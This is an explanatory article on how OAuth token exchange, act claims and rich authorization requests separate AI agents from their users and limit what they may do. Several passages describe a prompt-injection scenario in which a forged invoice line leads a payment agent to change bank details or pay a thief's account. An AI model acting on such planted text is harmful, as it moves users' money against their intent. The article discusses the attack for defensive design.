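# Delegation versus impersonation in identity standards for AI agents

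## How software gets permission to act for a user

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions for someone. Most useful actions happen in software run by others, such as a calendar, an airline's booking service, or a company's payment system, and these services require a credential. The credential can present the caller as the user, which identity engineers call impersonation, or as a separate party working for the user, which they call delegation. Much of the standards work on this difference builds on OAuth, a protocol from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The current version, OAuth 2.0, dates from 2012 and was designed for ordinary applications. The agent proposals of 2025 and 2026 mostly add to it.

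### Passwords, and what replaced them

Before OAuth, an application that needed something from a user's account on another service would ask for the user's password. A photo-printing site, for example, would use a customer's password to sign in to a photo-sharing site as the customer. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists several problems with this practice. Applications had to store the password, typically in clear text. They gained far more access than they needed, and users could not limit that access to certain data or a set period. Users could revoke one application's access only by changing the password, which cut off every other application too. A break-in at any application exposed the password and all the data it protected.

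Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026) add in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* that people reuse passwords, so one leak can open their accounts at unrelated services. Their text would replace the 2012 version, but it is still an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months and is not a standard. The OAuth working group plans to submit it to the IETF's steering group in December 2026.

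Password sharing also meant that the photo-sharing site could not distinguish the printing site from the customer, so anyone with the password had all of the customer's rights. This is the property of password sharing that matters most for agents.

OAuth addresses this by giving the application its own credential, called an access token, which the user approves and which can grant less than the user's full access. Four parties are involved in producing and using the token, and an example makes them easier to tell apart.

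### Maya and the 480-euro invoice

Maya is a purchasing manager. Her company's payments service allows her to read invoices, create payments of up to 10,000 euros, approve payments her colleagues have created, and edit suppliers' bank details. On Wednesday morning, she wants an AI agent to pay a supplier's 480-euro invoice that is due on Friday. The agent runs inside an assistant application from an outside vendor.

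Maya is the user, whom OAuth calls the resource owner. The assistant application is the client, the software that asks for a token. The company's login server is the authorization server, which authenticates the parties, records Maya's consent and issues tokens. The payments service is the resource server, which holds the invoices, moves the money and decides whether to accept a token.

Maya has much more authority than her errand requires. She has four kinds of authority, and the errand needs at most two. Her payment limit is about twenty times the invoice. She can pay any supplier, on any day, for as long as she has the job. If she gave the assistant her password, it would have all of that authority too.

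### One consent flow, step by step

The usual route to a token is the authorization code flow. With Maya's case filled in, it runs like this.

1. Maya tells the assistant to pay the invoice. The assistant has no access yet, so it sends her browser to the company's login server. The request carries the assistant's client identifier, the scopes it wants (short strings that name kinds of access), the address to which the browser should return, and a random value that lets the assistant recognize its own request when the answer comes back.
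2. The login server authenticates Maya, with a password and perhaps a second factor. The assistant sees none of this. The server then asks her whether the assistant may read invoices and create payments.
3. Maya agrees. The login server sends her browser back to the assistant with an authorization code, a temporary string that works once. Hardt recommends a lifetime of ten minutes at most.
4. The assistant sends the code straight to the login server, without going through the browser, and proves its own identity with credentials it received when its vendor registered it.
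5. The login server checks that it issued this code to this client and that the return address matches the earlier one. It then hands over an access token and, if it chooses, a refresh token, with which the assistant can later obtain new access tokens.
6. The assistant attaches the access token to its requests to the payments service. The service validates the token and, if it is valid, serves the request.

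Exchanging a code for the token has two benefits. The token never passes through the browser, where other software might pick it up, and the login server can authenticate the client as well as the user. The later *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues) requires clients that cannot keep a secret, such as phone apps, to use the PKCE extension, and recommends it for the rest. With PKCE, the client creates a new secret for each request, sends only a value derived from it in step 1, and reveals the secret in step 4, so a stolen code is useless without it.

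Hardt's 2012 text also kept an older practice, in which a client that the user trusted highly could collect the user's password and exchange it for a token. Lodderstedt and colleagues now forbid this because even an honest client is one more place a password can leak from, and because the practice trains people to type their passwords in the wrong places. The OAuth 2.1 draft omits the option.

### What the token contains

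To the client, an access token is an opaque string. It may be a mere reference number that the receiving service looks up, or it may contain the information itself under a digital signature. The common format for the second kind is the JSON Web Token, or JWT, a signed list of named statements called claims. Bertocci, in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, fixed a common set of claims after many vendors had each invented nearly the same layout. Decoded, Maya's token might look like this:

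```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "maya",
  "aud": "company-payments",
  "client_id": "invoice-assistant",
  "scope": "invoices.read payments.create",
  "iat": 1791363600,
  "exp": 1791367200,
  "jti": "7f3a91c2"
}
```

(In a real token iss and aud are normally web addresses, and sub is often a meaningless number.)

The iss claim identifies the issuer, here the login server. The sub (subject) claim identifies the person the token is about, and the aud (audience) claim identifies the service that should accept it. The iat and exp claims give the issue and expiry times in seconds since the start of 1970, and are an hour apart in this token. The jti claim is a serial number. Bertocci requires all of these claims, along with client_id, and says the token should include scope whenever the client asked for particular scopes.

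Two of these claims, sub and client_id, matter most for telling an agent from its user. Bertocci says that sub should identify the user if a user took part in granting access, and the client application if the application is acting on its own behalf. Maya's token therefore names Maya as its subject, even though Maya will never handle it. The assistant appears only in client_id, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues define in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* as the identifier of the client that requested the token.

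When the token arrives, the payments service verifies the signature and checks that the issuer is the login server it trusts, that aud includes the payments service, and that the expiry time in exp has not passed. A token that passes these checks is genuine, current and meant for this service. The service must still decide whether to allow a particular payment, and Bertocci leaves the details of that decision to the service.

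### Whoever holds it can use it

Most access tokens are bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any party in possession of it can use in any way that any other possessor can. The holder does not have to prove anything else, like a passenger whose named ticket is never checked against a passport. The assistant puts the token in a header of its request, after the word "Bearer".

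The client_id records which client requested the token, but not who is presenting it now. If the assistant passes the token to a plug-in, or a thief copies it from a log file, the payments service receives the same credential. Lodderstedt and colleagues therefore recommend sender-constrained tokens, which work only for a holder who can also prove they know a particular secret. This ties the token to one piece of software, but does not reveal what kind of software it is or whether a person or a model is making its decisions.

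The scopes limit what a token's holder can do. If the assistant tries to change a supplier's bank details with the token above, the payments service should refuse. Jones and Hardt define an error code for this case, insufficient_scope. The same attempt would have succeeded with Maya's password.

### What Maya agreed to

Maya allowed one application two kinds of access, but she did not approve a payment. The request that reached the login server did not include the supplier, the invoice, the 480-euro amount or the Friday date, because scope strings alone name kinds of access and seldom anything more specific. If the payments service only applies Maya's own limit to requests made under her name, the assistant can pay 10,000 euros to a stranger, even though every party issued and used the token correctly.

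Consent outlasts the access token. The token in the example expires after an hour, but the assistant can use a refresh token to get another, with the same or narrower scope, while Maya is away. It can keep doing this until the refresh token expires or someone revokes it. At the start, the login server may grant less than the client asked for, in which case it must report the difference. According to Hardt, it may also establish approval "via other means" than asking the user, so there may be no consent screen.

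A token with Maya in the sub claim is evidence that a client obtained access to her resources, but not that she is present. She may have been asleep at the time of the request. Hardt and colleagues insist that OAuth is a protocol for authorization, not for authenticating users, and they warn about a common shortcut in which an application uses a token to look up a user's identifier and treats the result as a login.

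Hardt and colleagues intend clients to receive "fewer privileges than those held by the user granting the access". Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend limiting a token's privileges to the minimum for the task at hand, and to particular services, resources and actions. The basic protocol doesn't enforce either limit. An authorization server can define a single scope that covers everything Maya can do, and a client can ask for it.

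### When the client chooses its own actions

Broad consent was tolerable with an ordinary application because the code limited the application to less than the user had authorized. If Maya had connected a conventional bill-paying program, the vendor's programmers would have decided in advance which requests it could send, and it would have created a payment when she pressed a button.

An agent has no such code. A model reads the instruction and the invoice and decides what to request next, so text in the invoice can influence its decision. A dishonest supplier could add a line saying that the supplier's bank account has changed, an attack known as prompt injection. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, observe that a model can give different outputs on identical inputs, and conclude that a credential verifying what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. The same could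 be said of a human employee or a buggy program, but it is a good reason to set the limits outside the agent.

Telling Maya's agent in its prompt to pay this one invoice and nothing else is not enough to limit what it can do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) explains that such a limit depends on the model obeying it, and that the service the agent connects to can't enforce a limit it never receives. The paper compares two tasks. Letting an agent read a calendar is much the same as letting any application read it, so the existing consent flow is enough. For buying a flight, the paper recommends giving the agent authority for specific booking services, storing the card securely, and setting a spending limit that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. Paying Maya's invoice calls for similar controls.

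South and colleagues also want third parties to be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent. In their invented example, a physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The portal treats it as a physician and opens the full patient record, including a video that the agent cannot use because it handles only text. The agent produces a diagnosis from the written notes, and the physician overlooks the caveat at the end. The example shows that a service may need to know who is acting even when the agent stays within its permissions.

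Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9 percent of organizations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6 percent run them on shared keys and others let them use people's credentials.

For Maya's payment, then, there are two things to ask of any credential the agent presents.

The first question is whether a token shows that an agent is acting. The token above barely does. Its sub claim identifies only Maya. Its client_id claim names the application, but the same application may have a "pay now" button, and the token would be identical if Maya pressed it herself. Token exchange later added an OAuth claim for the acting party, called act.

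The second is whether the token shows that the agent may do less than Maya. It does better here because it leaves out approvals and bank details, but it is still much broader than "480 euros, this supplier, by Friday".

Whether a token identifies the agent is a separate question from what it lets the agent do. Jones and colleagues, who wrote the definitions of impersonation and delegation that OAuth uses, note that impersonation can be limited in scope or time, or to a single use. The login server could issue a token that identifies the agent and carries all four of Maya's powers. The company's records would then be accurate, but the suppliers' bank details would be open to anyone who can add a sentence to an invoice. The server could instead issue a token that names only Maya and allows one payment of 480 euros. The loss could not exceed 480 euros, but if the money went to the wrong account,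 the record would show that Maya had sent it.

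## Impersonation and delegation in OAuth token exchange

A login server can produce either of those two tokens for Maya's agent through token exchange, a procedure in which a client hands in one token and receives another. Jones and colleagues published it in January 2020 as RFC 8693. (RFCs are the numbered documents in which the IETF publishes its standards.) The definitions in the RFC don't settle how much an agent may do, although at first glance they seem to.

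### The two definitions

In the definitions, A is the party that acts, B is the party whose rights A uses, and C is a service that A calls. For Maya's errand, A is the agent, B is Maya and C is the payments service.

Under impersonation, as Jones and colleagues define it, A receives "all the rights that B has within some defined rights context", and anyone dealing with A there finds it "indistinguishable" from B. For practical purposes, whoever receives the token is dealing with B. Other parts of the identity system, such as the login server that issued the token, may know that A is impersonating B, but the definition doesn't require it.

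Under delegation, "principal A still has its own identity separate from B", where a principal is any person or program that an identity system can name. Everyone involved understands that "B may have delegated some of its rights to A" and that A acts as B's representative. When a party acts only for itself, neither delegation nor impersonation is involved.

The distinction is older than token exchange. *WS-Trust 1.4* (Nadalin, Goodner and colleagues, 2012) had already given XML-based web services two elements for requesting such tokens, OnBehalfOf and ActAs. Microsoft's developer note *Windows Identity Foundation (WIF)* describes OnBehalfOf as the element for impersonation and ActAs as the one for delegation, roughly the reverse of what the names suggest.

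### An exchange for Maya's agent

Suppose the company has registered the agent at its login server under the name payment-agent, so that the agent can get tokens of its own. The assistant application already holds the access token that came from Maya's consent, with scopes for reading invoices and creating payments. It now wants a token just for making the payment, and sends the login server this request, shown with descriptions in place of the long encoded tokens:

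```
grant_type         = urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
subject_token      = (Maya's access token)
subject_token_type = urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
actor_token        = (the agent's own token)
actor_token_type   = urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
audience           = company-payments
scope              = payments.create
```

The grant_type line marks the request as a token exchange. The required subject_token represents the party on whose behalf the client makes the request, and the optional actor_token represents the party that will act. Each token comes with a type so that the server can interpret it.

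The audience parameter names the service where the client means to use the new token. A client that knows only the service's web address can send that in the resource parameter instead. The scope parameter lists the access the client wants. A client may name several services and several scopes, but it is then asking for every scope at every service, and Jones and colleagues advise restraint.

The client in an exchange can be a service rather than an application like the assistant. In Jones and colleagues' main example, a service receives a user's token and exchanges it for one that works at a backend service. The new token lasts one minute.

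The login server validates both tokens in the request and applies its own policy. It would normally authenticate the client too, although the specification leaves this to each deployment. Skipping client authentication is risky because anyone with a stolen token could then trade it for others.

If the request succeeds, the server returns an ordinary OAuth response. The new token is in a field called access_token, a name the designers kept for historical reasons even though the token may be of another kind. The response also gives the token's type, usually its lifetime and, as in the consent flow, the scope if it differs from the one requested. It usually doesn't include a refresh token. If either incoming token is invalid or unacceptable under the server's policy, the server returns an invalid_request error. If the server won't issue a token for the target service, it should return invalid_target.

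The exchange normally leaves the old tokens valid and creates no lasting link between them and the new one. If someone revokes Maya's first token, the second keeps working until it expires, unless the deployment passes revocations along. The new token can also outlive the old one. In the specification's two appendix examples, the new token expires after the user's original token, by about 50 minutes in one and 59 minutes in the other.

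### Two tokens, one difference

Here are two tokens that the login server might return for Maya's agent, decoded. (I have left out the serial numbers, which would differ in practice.)

```
WITHOUT THE ACTOR                      WITH THE ACTOR

{                                      {
  "iss": "company-login",                "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "maya",                         "sub": "maya",
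  "aud": "company-payments",             "aud": "company-payments",
  "client_id": "invoice-assistant",      "client_id": "invoice-assistant",
  "scope": "payments.create",            "scope": "payments.create",
  "iat": 1791363900,                     "iat": 1791363900,
  "exp": 1791364200                      "exp": 1791364200,

"act": { "sub": "payment-agent" }
}                                      }
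```

The left-hand token represents impersonation and the right-hand token represents delegation. Jones and colleagues call the right-hand one a composite token because it contains information about more than one party. Both tokens name the same person, service and scope, and both last five minutes. A payments service that checks only those details will accept either token for the same payment.

The act claim is an object with claims of its own, which identify the actor. Here there is one, sub. If that name could belong to different parties in different systems, the object can add iss to say whose naming system it comes from. (An act claim can also contain another act claim, for when one agent passes the task to another.)

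An act claim can identify a payment agent, but it can't limit that agent to payments of up to 480 euros. Jones and colleagues confine the claim to the actor's identity and say that claims such as an expiry time or an audience mean nothing inside it. Any limit has to go in the main body of the token, where it applies whether or not the act claim is present.

An act claim also doesn't show what kind of party the actor is. In the specification's example, admin@example.com acts for user@example.com, which looks like a human administrator helping a customer. If a colleague covered for Maya during her holiday, the resulting token could have the same structure as the agent's.

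In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) proposes a claim for this purpose called sub_profile, which can hold the value ai_agent. He advises issuers to withhold the claim from services that don't need it, because it can reveal sensitive information about a user's behaviour and tools. The document is an individual Internet-Draft that expires on 1 November 2026.

### Who may become the actor

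If the assistant leaves out the actor_token, the login server receives a token about Maya but none about the assistant. Jones and colleagues note in their appendix that delegation is then impossible. In their example, a client exchanges a token about bdc@example.net for another with the same subject and the same three scopes (orders, profile and history), addressed to a different service. That service can't tell the new token's holder apart from bdc@example.net.

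When the client does supply an actor_token, the server still has to decide whether this actor may act for this user. Proving that it is payment-agent doesn't entitle a program to use Maya's rights. One way to settle this is to write the answer into Maya's token beforehand, with a claim called may_act:

```
"sub": "maya",
"scope": "invoices.read payments.create",
"may_act": { "sub": "payment-agent" }
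```

The may_act claim belongs in the token being exchanged, and the act claim in the token the login server issues. The server can compare the name in may_act with the name in the actor_token and refuse the request if they differ. Like act, may_act holds only an identity, so it can't limit the amount, the supplier or the date.

The may_act claim can authorize impersonation as well as delegation. Jones and colleagues describe a server using it to check whether a party may take part in "the requested delegation or impersonation". So a claim naming payment-agent could lead to either of the two tokens above. Even if the company's consent screen had told Maya that payment-agent may act for her, she wouldn't know whether the payments service would see the agent's name.

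McGuinness also uses may_act in a way that complicates the remark in the appendix. Even without an actor_token, the login server usually knows which client is making the request, because the client has just authenticated itself. Under McGuinness's rules, if that client can keep a secret and Maya's token names it in may_act, the server writes the client into the act claim. The result is delegation from a subject_token alone. The original text arguably allows this, because it describes may_act as authorizing "the client (or party identified in the actor_token)". On either reading, a subject_token with no evidence about the actor results in impersonation.

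Including an actor_token doesn't guarantee delegation either. Jones and colleagues leave the decision to issue a composite token "at the discretion of the authorization server" and its policies. The login server could check the agent's token, conclude that the agent is allowed to act for Maya, and still return the left-hand token.

The assistant might never find out whether the new token names an actor, because no response field shows this and OAuth clients are supposed to treat access tokens as opaque. McGuinness's profile would close this gap for servers that adopt it. If a client asks for a delegated token and the server can't confirm the actor or its right to act, the server must refuse the request rather than issue a token that omits the actor.

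### Visibility and authority

Outside its definitions, the specification doesn't support the conclusion that an impersonating agent gets all rights and a delegated agent gets fewer. A reader could fairly draw that conclusion from the definitions, because the one for impersonation contains the word "all" and the one for delegation contains "some".

Impersonation gives A all of B's rights "within some defined rights context", which can be as narrow as a single use. When Jones and colleagues first introduce the two ideas, they describe impersonation, not delegation, as giving A "a limited access credential", one that still identifies B. In the same passage, they describe delegation as A using its own credentials with a note that it is acting for B.

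The definition of delegation says that B may have delegated "some" of its rights to A, but no rule requires the delegation to be partial. The closest thing to such a rule is the security advice, which warns that passing one party's rights to another invites abuse and suggests reducing the danger with the scope claim and ordinary measures such as short token lifetimes. That advice covers both delegation and impersonation, and it contains none of the capitalized words, such as MUST and SHOULD, that IETF documents use to mark requirements.

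The issued token also keeps every scope of the subject token in both of the appendix's worked examples. The impersonation example has three scopes, and the delegation example has two, status and feed. These are only illustrations, but the delegation example would have been the natural place to show rights shrinking.

The specification also doesn't require the new token's scope to fit inside the old one's. It says that the new token "might be" more narrowly scoped. McGuinness instructs servers to reduce scope as section 4 of RFC 8693 requires, but that section defines claims and has no such requirement. The login server's policy determines whether an exchange reduces authority.

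McGuinness defines delegation more narrowly, as authorizing an actor to exercise "a subset of the principal's rights". But he standardizes only how tokens represent the actor. Each deployment still decides which actor may use which scope for which user, so his definition doesn't require any server to grant fewer rights.

In RFC 8693, the choice between impersonation and delegation determines whether the agent is visible to the receiving service. Other parts of the token, mainly the scope, audience and expiry time, determine how much the agent may do. Visibility and authority can vary independently, so there are four combinations. In the table below, payments.full stands for a scope that covers all four of Maya's powers at the payments service, and I assume the service records the actor when a token names one.

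| | All of Maya's rights at the payments service | Part of them |
|---|---|---|
| **Token does not name the agent** | sub: maya; scope: payments.full. A forged line in an invoice could lead the agent to change a supplier's bank details. The log would show Maya changing them. | sub: maya; scope: payments.create, for five minutes. The agent can't touch the bank details. The log shows Maya making a payment. |
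| **Token names the agent** | sub: maya; act: payment-agent; scope: payments.full. The same forged line could do the same damage. The log would show payment-agent changing the details for Maya. | sub: maya; act: payment-agent; scope: payments.create, for five minutes. The agent can't touch the bank details. The log shows payment-agent making a payment for Maya. |

If I had to choose between the two mixed cells for an agent that reads strangers' invoices, I would take the top-right one. It protects the bank details, while the bottom-left one only makes it easier to find out afterwards what happened to them. The bottom-left cell is also easier to choose by mistake, because a company that has done the work of adding act claims to its tokens might suppose that it has also limited what its agents can do.

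The right-hand column is cruder than it looks, since payments.create is still far broader than one 480-euro invoice.

The rows and columns are connected in one case. A payments service that receives the agent's name can apply a stricter rule to the agent than to Maya, such as a lower payment limit. The act claim then leads to less authority, but only because the service has a rule that uses it.

### Cases that fit the table badly

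**An agent behind a client_id.** Maya's original token, issued when she consented, names the assistant application in client_id and has no act claim. The payments service can distinguish it from a token Maya obtained through another program, so the agent isn't strictly "indistinguishable" from her. Does that difference make this arrangement delegation?

A token's client_id probably doesn't count as naming the actor. Bertocci's format for access tokens requires a client_id in every token, so if it did count, every token in that format that a client obtained for a user would be a delegation token, and the act claim would be mostly redundant.

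Many companies read client_id that way, though. McGuinness calls the practice implicit delegation and says it breaks down when one registration serves several agents, when a request passes through an intermediary, and when a token crosses into another organization. One of his sample tokens has a travel assistant's identifier in client_id and another provider's concierge bot in act. A service that checked only client_id would attribute the bot's bookings to the travel assistant.

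Under his rules, client_id never identifies the actor, and a server may not add an act claim merely because the client and the user are different. I would put Maya's original token in the top row of the table. If the vendor registers each agent as a separate client, the company can infer more from client_id, but it has to learn about the separate registrations from somewhere other than the token.

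A service account is for software rather than a person. Suppose the company runs payment-agent and six other programs under one such account, finance-bot, which may pay any supplier up to 50,000 euros. The token's sub is finance-bot, and Maya doesn't appear in it. Many organizations run their agents on shared keys, so this arrangement probably isn't rare.

Both rows of the table assume that the token names Maya, so this token doesn't fit the table. The definitions don't help much either. Each of the seven programs is in effect impersonating the account, since the payments service can't tell them apart, but none of them is impersonating Maya or acting as her delegate in any way the service could detect.

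The agent also uses the account's authority rather than Maya's, and that authority can exceed hers. She isn't allowed to create a payment of more than 10,000 euros, but if she asks the agent for one of 15,000, the account can make it. The company could improve this by using a token with Maya in the `sub` claim and finance-bot in the `act` claim. The record would then include her name, and the service could apply her limit. The `act` claim would still show only that the actor was one of seven programs.

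When payment-agent compares the day's payments with the bank statement each night, it acts for itself, using a token with its own name in sub and no act claim. Jones and colleagues exclude this case from both impersonation and delegation. No user is involved, so the agent cannot hold too many of a user's rights, although the company could have given the agent itself too many.

The same token causes a problem if the agent uses it the next morning to pay Maya's invoice. The payments service treats payment-agent as acting on its own behalf, so it doesn't apply Maya's limit or record her name. Only the instruction Maya typed into the assistant shows that the agent is acting on her behalf, and neither the login server nor the payments service has received it.

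Adding an act claim that names payment-agent wouldn't help, because according to McGuinness a token doesn't represent delegation when its subject and actor are the same party. A correct token needs Maya in sub, and the agent has to start from something she approved to get one.

### The case for leaving the agent out

If a login server can add the act claim, why would anyone leave it out?

The main reason to use impersonation is compatibility with older software. Suppose the payments service dates from 2005. It identifies employees by user name and uses those names to apply payment limits and check who may pay which supplier. A credential that identifies only Maya works there without code changes.

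Token exchange can also produce credentials in older formats, such as SAML assertions, which are signed XML statements about a user. Jones and colleagues don't say how non-JWT tokens should represent two parties. Their specification therefore gives a service that accepts only SAML no standard way to detect that payment-agent is involved.

The argument is weaker for services that read JWTs. Both tokens shown earlier have Maya in sub, so a service that checks sub and scope and ignores claims it doesn't recognize will handle them identically. The older service could accept the delegation token without changes. Until someone updated the service, it would ignore the agent's name, and the company would be no worse off than with impersonation.

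Privacy is another argument for impersonation. McGuinness points out that delegation information can reveal how a user behaves, how a company's systems fit together and which software vendors it uses, and he recommends disclosing only what the recipient needs. If Maya's agent logs in to a supplier's website to download an invoice, the supplier may not need to know which AI vendor her company has hired, and an impersonation token doesn't include that information.

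Impersonation weakens accountability. If the agent sends the 480 euros to the wrong account at 9:07, while Maya is in a meeting, the payments service's log shows only Maya's name.

Even with impersonation, if the login server authenticated the client and logged the exchange, staff could match its record to the payments service's record by time. That might well work within one company. It gets much harder if the payments service belongs to another company, which can't read the login server's log, or if Maya was signed in and making payments herself that morning.

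Matching logs also helps only after the fact. At 9:08, an operator at the payments service who notices something odd can block Maya's account or leave it alone, but cannot block only payment-agent or find the other payments it has made that morning in the names of Maya's colleagues.

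## How a token states what the agent may do

Naming `payment-agent` in the token would not have stopped the 480 euros from going to the wrong account at 9:07, though it would have helped the operator at 9:08. In an ordinary access token, the `scope`, `aud` and `exp` claims limit what the agent can do.

### Scope strings

A client asks for limited access by listing scopes, which Jones and colleagues describe as case-sensitive strings separated by spaces. They leave the meaning of each string to the service that uses it, which should explain it in its documentation. OAuth itself attaches no meaning to payments.create, and the dot is only a naming convention. At Maya's company the string lets the holder create payments, but another company could use the same string to let the holder only draft payments that a person must release.

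The string payments.create doesn't specify the supplier, invoice, amount or deadline, which were missing from Maya's consent request. It also doesn't specify the number of payments, so it doesn't stop the agent from paying again when Maya wants it to pay only once.

The company could define narrower strings. A scope called payments.create.under500 would cut the largest single payment from 10,000 euros to 500 with little effort. But covering every combination of 40 suppliers and five bands of amounts would take 200 strings, and none of them would specify Friday or the invoice.

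### Every scope at every service

Scopes get broader when a client asks for several services at once. Suppose Maya also has the agent handle her rent. It needs to read her calendar, to see when she gets back from a trip, and to write to her bank, to schedule the transfer. The assistant could put both needs into one token exchange:

```
audience = calendar
audience = bank
scope    = read write
```

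Under Jones and colleagues' rule, this is a request for every listed scope at every listed service. They call the result a Cartesian product, which means the set of all possible pairs. Two scopes and two services make four permissions, and Maya wanted two of them:

| | Calendar | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| **read** | Wanted | Not wanted: the agent can read her account history |
| **write** | Not wanted: the agent can move or delete her meetings | Wanted |

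A client that names three scopes and four services in one request is asking for twelve permissions, because the request format cannot tie a scope to a single service. An assistant that needs to read the calendar and write at the bank should therefore make two exchanges, one for each service. Distinct scope names such as calendar.read and bank.write also help, because calendar.read would grant nothing at the bank. A login server can refuse a request that is too broad, and Jones and colleagues let it return the invalid_target error to tell the client that it named too many services.

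### Audience and expiry

The payroll system should reject a token whose only audience is the payments service, which limits where a thief can use a stolen token. Within the payments service, the thief can still do whatever the token's scope allows.

The expiry time limits how long the token works, but software can do a lot in a short time. If the agent uses the five-minute token with payments.create to send one request a second, and the payments service checks only Maya's limit of 10,000 euros per payment, the agent can create 300 payments worth 3 million euros in total.

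Expiry is also a poor way to express Maya's deadline, because exp describes only the token and the deadline applies to the payment. The five-minute token expires on Wednesday morning, so if the payments service is down for an hour, the assistant has to get another. A token that lasted until midnight on Friday would match the deadline but leave more than two days for misuse.

### Writing the payment into the token

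*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell), which the IETF published in May 2023 as RFC 9396, adds a standard OAuth parameter, authorization_details, that can state permissions more exactly than scopes. It describes scopes as good enough for a request to read someone's profile, but not for a request to transfer 45 euros to a particular merchant.

The parameter holds a list of objects, in the same name-and-value notation as the tokens shown earlier. Each object must have a type, and the type determines which other fields it may contain. For Maya's invoice, the list could look like this:

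```
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "payment_initiation",
    "actions": ["initiate"],
    "locations": ["company-payments"],
    "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "480.00" },
    "creditorName": "(the supplier)",
    "creditorAccount": { "iban": "(the supplier's account number)" },
    "remittanceInformationUnstructured": "Invoice 2291"
  }
]
```

(The field names come from the specification's own example. A real locations field would usually hold a web address.)

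The assistant sends this to the login server instead of scopes. The server must reject the request if it doesn't recognize the type or finds a field that the type doesn't allow. Otherwise it asks Maya to approve the payment and, if she agrees, issues a token and reports the granted details to the assistant. It must also make those details available to the payments service, either as a claim in the token or in its response when the service queries the server about the token (introspection). If the assistant then tries to pay 4,800 euros, or to pay a different account, the request doesn't match the grant and the payments service should refuse it.

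| Maya's terms | payments.create | The object above |
|---|---|---|
| Create a payment, don't approve one | Yes | Yes |
| 480 euros | No | Yes |
| To this supplier's account | No | Yes |
| By Friday | No | Only if the company adds a date field |
| Once | No | Only if the payments service keeps count |
| For this invoice | No | As a line of text, which the service may not check |

API designers can add custom fields, so the company could include a date and a maximum number of payments in its type. It would then have to program the payments service to check the date and record which tokens it has already accepted. Without that record, an agent that sent one request a second for five minutes could pay the supplier 300 times, for a total of 144,000 euros.

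The object also protects Maya from a forged invoice only if the right account number goes into it. If the agent copies the number from the forged invoice, the login server will show Maya the thief's account, and she has to notice. It would be safer to take the number from the company's own supplier records. Lodderstedt and colleagues leave room for this, because a type can let the client leave a field blank for the login server to fill during consent. In one of their examples, a client asks for account information without naming any accounts, and the user picks them on the login server's page. (Turning Maya's plain-language instruction into the other fields is a separate problem.)

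A careless request can lose this precision, because one object grants every combination of the values in its fields, just as scopes and services combine. Lodderstedt and colleagues show an object that lists the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "contacts" and "photos", which grants all four combinations. A client that needs only to read contacts and write photos has to send two objects.

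A token can carry both scopes and authorization details, but mixing them is riskier. Lodderstedt and colleagues treat the two as independent requirements that each API combines in its own way. If Maya's token contained both the 480-euro object and payments.create, the payments service could treat the scope as permission for any payment. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that an API use only one of the two forms.

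### Who defines the types

The type payment_initiation is an example, and payments services are not required to support it. Each authorization server controls what its types mean, and an API's designers would normally define them. RFC 9396 provides five optional fields that types can reuse: locations, actions, datatypes, identifier and privileges. The API determines the allowed values for these fields.

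It is hard to tell whether one grant is narrower than another, because the answer depends on how the API defines its permissions. A grant for 480 euros is narrower than a grant for 500 if the amount is a ceiling, but if it is an exact sum, the grants are for two different payments. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe an API in which write access includes read access, so a client with a write grant can later request a read token without asking the user again. Another API could treat the two as separate permissions. They conclude that no standard method exists for comparing two arbitrary requests. This is awkward when an agent hands part of its task to another agent, because the login server has to confirm that the new grant is no broader than the old one.

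Supporting a new type also takes more work than supporting a new scope. A scope may need only one more line on the consent screen, while a type needs a definition, a way to display it to the user, and a receiving service that enforces it. An authorization server can publish the names of the types it supports, but clients have to learn from documentation or private arrangement what a valid object of each type contains. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Remediation* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes that authorization servers publish a machine-readable description of each type, but it is an Internet-Draft.

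The signs of adoption are scattered. Zehavi's July 2026 slides, *RAR Metadata & Error Remediation*, list interest in his draft or adoption of it at three places: the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools; HelseID, a login service in Norwegian health care; and Raiffeisen Bank International, his employer. The list covers one draft and doesn't show how many systems handle RFC 9396. In *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, DeCock (2026) wrote in August that his company Duende, which sells login server software, was "actively considering" support for RFC 9396, more than three years after its publication. One vendor is weak evidence, but a company that wants to use authorization details should check that its login server can handle them.

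### Approval at the moment of action

Authorization details work when someone can describe the action beforehand. If Maya asks the agent to pay everything due by Friday, nobody knows which payments to authorize until the agent has gone through the invoices. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one way agents differ from the applications OAuth was built for, since the permissions an agent needs may emerge only as it works.

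*OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) lets the receiving service ask for approval of a particular action when the request arrives. Suppose the company's payments service requires fresh approval for the first payment to any new bank account. Maya's agent holds a token with payments.create, and the forged invoice has given the agent a new account number.

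1. The agent asks the payments service to send 480 euros to that account. A header in its request signals that it can handle challenges.
2. The service refuses with the error transaction_authorization_required and returns a signed challenge. This contains an authorization_details object for the payment, a transaction identifier, an expiry time, the reason for asking and the name of the login server that should deal with it.
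3. The agent passes the challenge to the assistant application without changing it. The application checks the signature and can show Maya the details, so that she can stop the process there.
4. The application sends the challenge to the login server, which validates it and determines who has to approve. That could be Maya or her manager, or a company policy could settle the matter automatically. The application polls for the result, by default every five seconds.
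5. After approval, the login server issues a new access token for this payment alone. It may narrow the details in the challenge but must not broaden them.
6. The agent repeats its request with the new token. The service checks the transaction identifier and the details before it moves any money.

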